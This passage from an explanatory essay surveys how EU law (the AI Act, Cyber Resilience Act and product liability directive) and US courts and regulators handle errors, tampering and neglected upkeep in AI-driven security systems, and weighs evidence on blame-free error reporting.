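The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, reserves its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Makers of these systems must use training data that are relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The systems must log events automatically, and makers and users must keep the logs for at least six months. The systems must also be accurate, robust and secure, with protection against poisoned data. Makers must design them so that people can oversee and overrule them, and users must give those people training, authority and support.

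For systems that pick a face out of a gallery, the logs must show which gallery the user searched and who verified the result, so an officer relying on another organisation's match could find out how it was made. Two trained people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the EU or its member states can waive this rule for police. Even when the rule applies, two people comparing the same photographs may both be misled by the same lookalike. The six-month minimum for keeping logs would also be too short for a case like Ibrahim's, in which the agent learned of his error almost nine years later.

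The Act deals with upkeep indirectly. A maker's instructions must state what maintenance a system needs and how often, and users must follow the instructions. These rules could help a victim show that an owner neglected repairs, but they do not oblige a legislature to fund the repairs.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, including face matching, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028. The dates were moved partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines and only one finished standard for high-risk systems.

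The amended law also lets a maker keep selling a type of system that was on the market before the deadline without new obligations, but the full duties apply if its design changes significantly. This gives makers of old face-matching systems a reason to avoid changing them, which is the wrong incentive for a model that loses accuracy through drift. The strength of that incentive depends largely on whether regulators treat ordinary retraining as a significant design change.

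Many AI-controlled security systems will fall outside the strict rules even after 2027. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude AI used solely for cybersecurity from the high-risk category for critical infrastructure. An AI fire alarm in a cloud computing centre is high-risk because it protects people and buildings from physical harm, but a detector that looks for intruders in the centre's computers is not. The draft also generally excludes number-plate readers, weapon detectors and gunshot detectors used by police, because they examine vehicles, objects and sounds rather than people.

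That reasoning leaves out what happens after the alert. The system examined a car in the Plymouth case and a bag of crisps in the Kenwood case, but the police stopped the people next to them. A gun detector that sends officers automatically might still count as high-risk under a separate entry on the list, which covers dispatching emergency services. The Commission published the draft for consultation in May 2026, so its examples could change.

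The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which removes missile warning altogether. Ordinary police work is not exempt.

Almost everyone else who makes or uses AI at work must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. Until July 2026 the law required them to ensure, as far as they could, that staff understood it well enough. Now they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. A European school that trained nobody before switching on a gun detector would probably still be in breach, but one that held a single poor training session might not be.

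### Reporting flaws and paying for defects

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also passed in 2024, covers most software and connected devices on sale in the EU, including malware detectors and security cameras. It does not cover products made exclusively for national security or defence, and it may not cover a bot filter that runs only on its vendor's network.

Under the timetable adopted in 2024, reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and the other main duties start on 11 December 2027. A maker must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours, and a fuller report within 72 hours, of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. A vendor in OPSSHIELD's position that sells in the EU therefore has to report a poisoned update within a day of discovering it. From December 2027, makers will also have to supply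 free security updates for a support period of normally at least five years.

Under the amended AI Act, high-risk systems that meet the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements will also count as meeting the AI Act's security requirements, to the extent that the maker's formal declaration covers them.

Product liability law applies after harm has occurred. The EU's new directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence and, in technically complex cases, can presume a defect. A maker can be liable for failing to supply a security update, and if a defect let a hacker in, the hacker's part in the harm does not reduce the maker's liability.

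But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, loss of property not used solely for work, and loss of data not used for work at all. A company whose computers crash cannot claim, nor can someone who spends a night in jail after a false match but suffers no medically recognised illness.

The three laws reach different sources of error:

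| Law | Data | Software | Tampering | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, for high-risk systems | Training data, and live input that the user controls | Accuracy and robustness | Poisoned data and altered models | Upkeep listed in the instructions, but not its funding |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Protection from unauthorised changes, but not false labels or outdated lists | Flaws that attackers can exploit | Security requirements and reports of attacks | Security updates, but not broken cameras |
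| Product liability directive | Bad training data that makes a product unsafe, but probably not a police force's own list | Defects that injure people or damage private property | Attacks that a defect made possible | Missing updates, but not the owner's neglected repairs |

These laws are hardest to apply to an owner who stops paying for repairs. Victims usually have to rely on national negligence law, under which they must prove that the owner was careless and that this carelessness caused the harm.

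### Cases in American courts

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, so courts apply older law. In October 2024 Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike in Georgia over the July outage, which Delta said had cost it more than $500 million. In May 2025 a state judge allowed claims including gross negligence and computer trespass to proceed, without deciding whether Delta had proved them. Delta alleged that testing the update on a single computer would have exposed the fault. It had to allege more than an ordinary error because CrowdStrike relied on a contract that limited its liability. CrowdStrike also blamed Delta's own systems for the airline's slow recovery.

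The Federal Trade Commission has acted against both users and sellers of AI security systems. In December 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. The agency alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches and that Rite Aid had used poor-quality pictures, failed to test or monitor accuracy, and not trained its staff properly. The case was unusual in covering errors in data, upkeep and human review together. In November 2024 Evolv, which makes weapons scanners, settled charges that it had exaggerated what they could detect, and agreed to let some schools cancel their contracts. Neither settlement decided whether anyone had a right to damages for a false alarm or a missed weapon. The lawsuits over Omnilert at Kenwood and in Nashville may test that question.

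Makers of military systems have a defence that other vendors lack. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a helicopter's escape hatch, the Supreme Court protected contractors from state-law claims over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers known to it but not to the government. The rule makes the government responsible for a bad specification it approved. But the government is largely immune from claims over such decisions, so an injured soldier may have nobody to sue.

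### Does reporting without blame reduce errors?

Fear of a lawsuit or dismissal gives people a reason to hide errors, including those that have not yet hurt anyone. Aviation has tried hardest to remove that fear. Since 1976 the US space agency NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics and removes their names. It has received more than two million reports. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate acts, which is the same distinction that just culture makes.

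Legal protection clearly increases reporting. After Denmark changed its law in 2001 to protect air traffic controllers who reported their errors, its air traffic service received about 980 reports in a year, up from about 15 the year before. Report counts cannot show whether errors fell, though. Suppose a control centre has 100 errors a month and staff report 10% of them. If protection raises that share to 60% and the lessons cut the number of errors to 80, reports rise from 10 to 48 a month even though safety has improved.

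Accident figures are better evidence for blame-free reporting. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between the US government and the industry, credits its work with much of an 83% fall in the risk of death on US commercial flights between 1998 and 2008. The team used reports and flight data to choose what to fix. But airlines were also fitting better warning equipment and retiring old aircraft in those years, and no comparable group of airlines went without reporting. Blame-free reporting probably helps when someone acts on the reports, but how much of the fall it caused can't be determined from these figures.

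Security differs from aviation in ways that weaken the comparison. Attackers may read incident reports, and a published account of which cameras are broken or which exemption hides a malicious program can help someone break in before the owner fixes the problem. An insider could pass off sabotage as a mistake to win protection. Pilots usually know when they have had a near miss, but an analyst who dismissed a real threat may never find out and so has nothing to report.

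Confidential reporting can reduce the risk that disclosing a weakness helps attackers. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers report to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the team that receives a report can delay passing it on when wider circulation would be dangerous. But secrecy can become a habit and keep warnings from people who need them, as when Patriot crews never learned what the Israeli data meant for them. Security organisations can withhold the details of a weakness until they have repaired it and share everything else immediately. For example, they could tell every school with a gun detector that zooming in on a picture can hide the word "cancelled" without giving an attacker anything useful.
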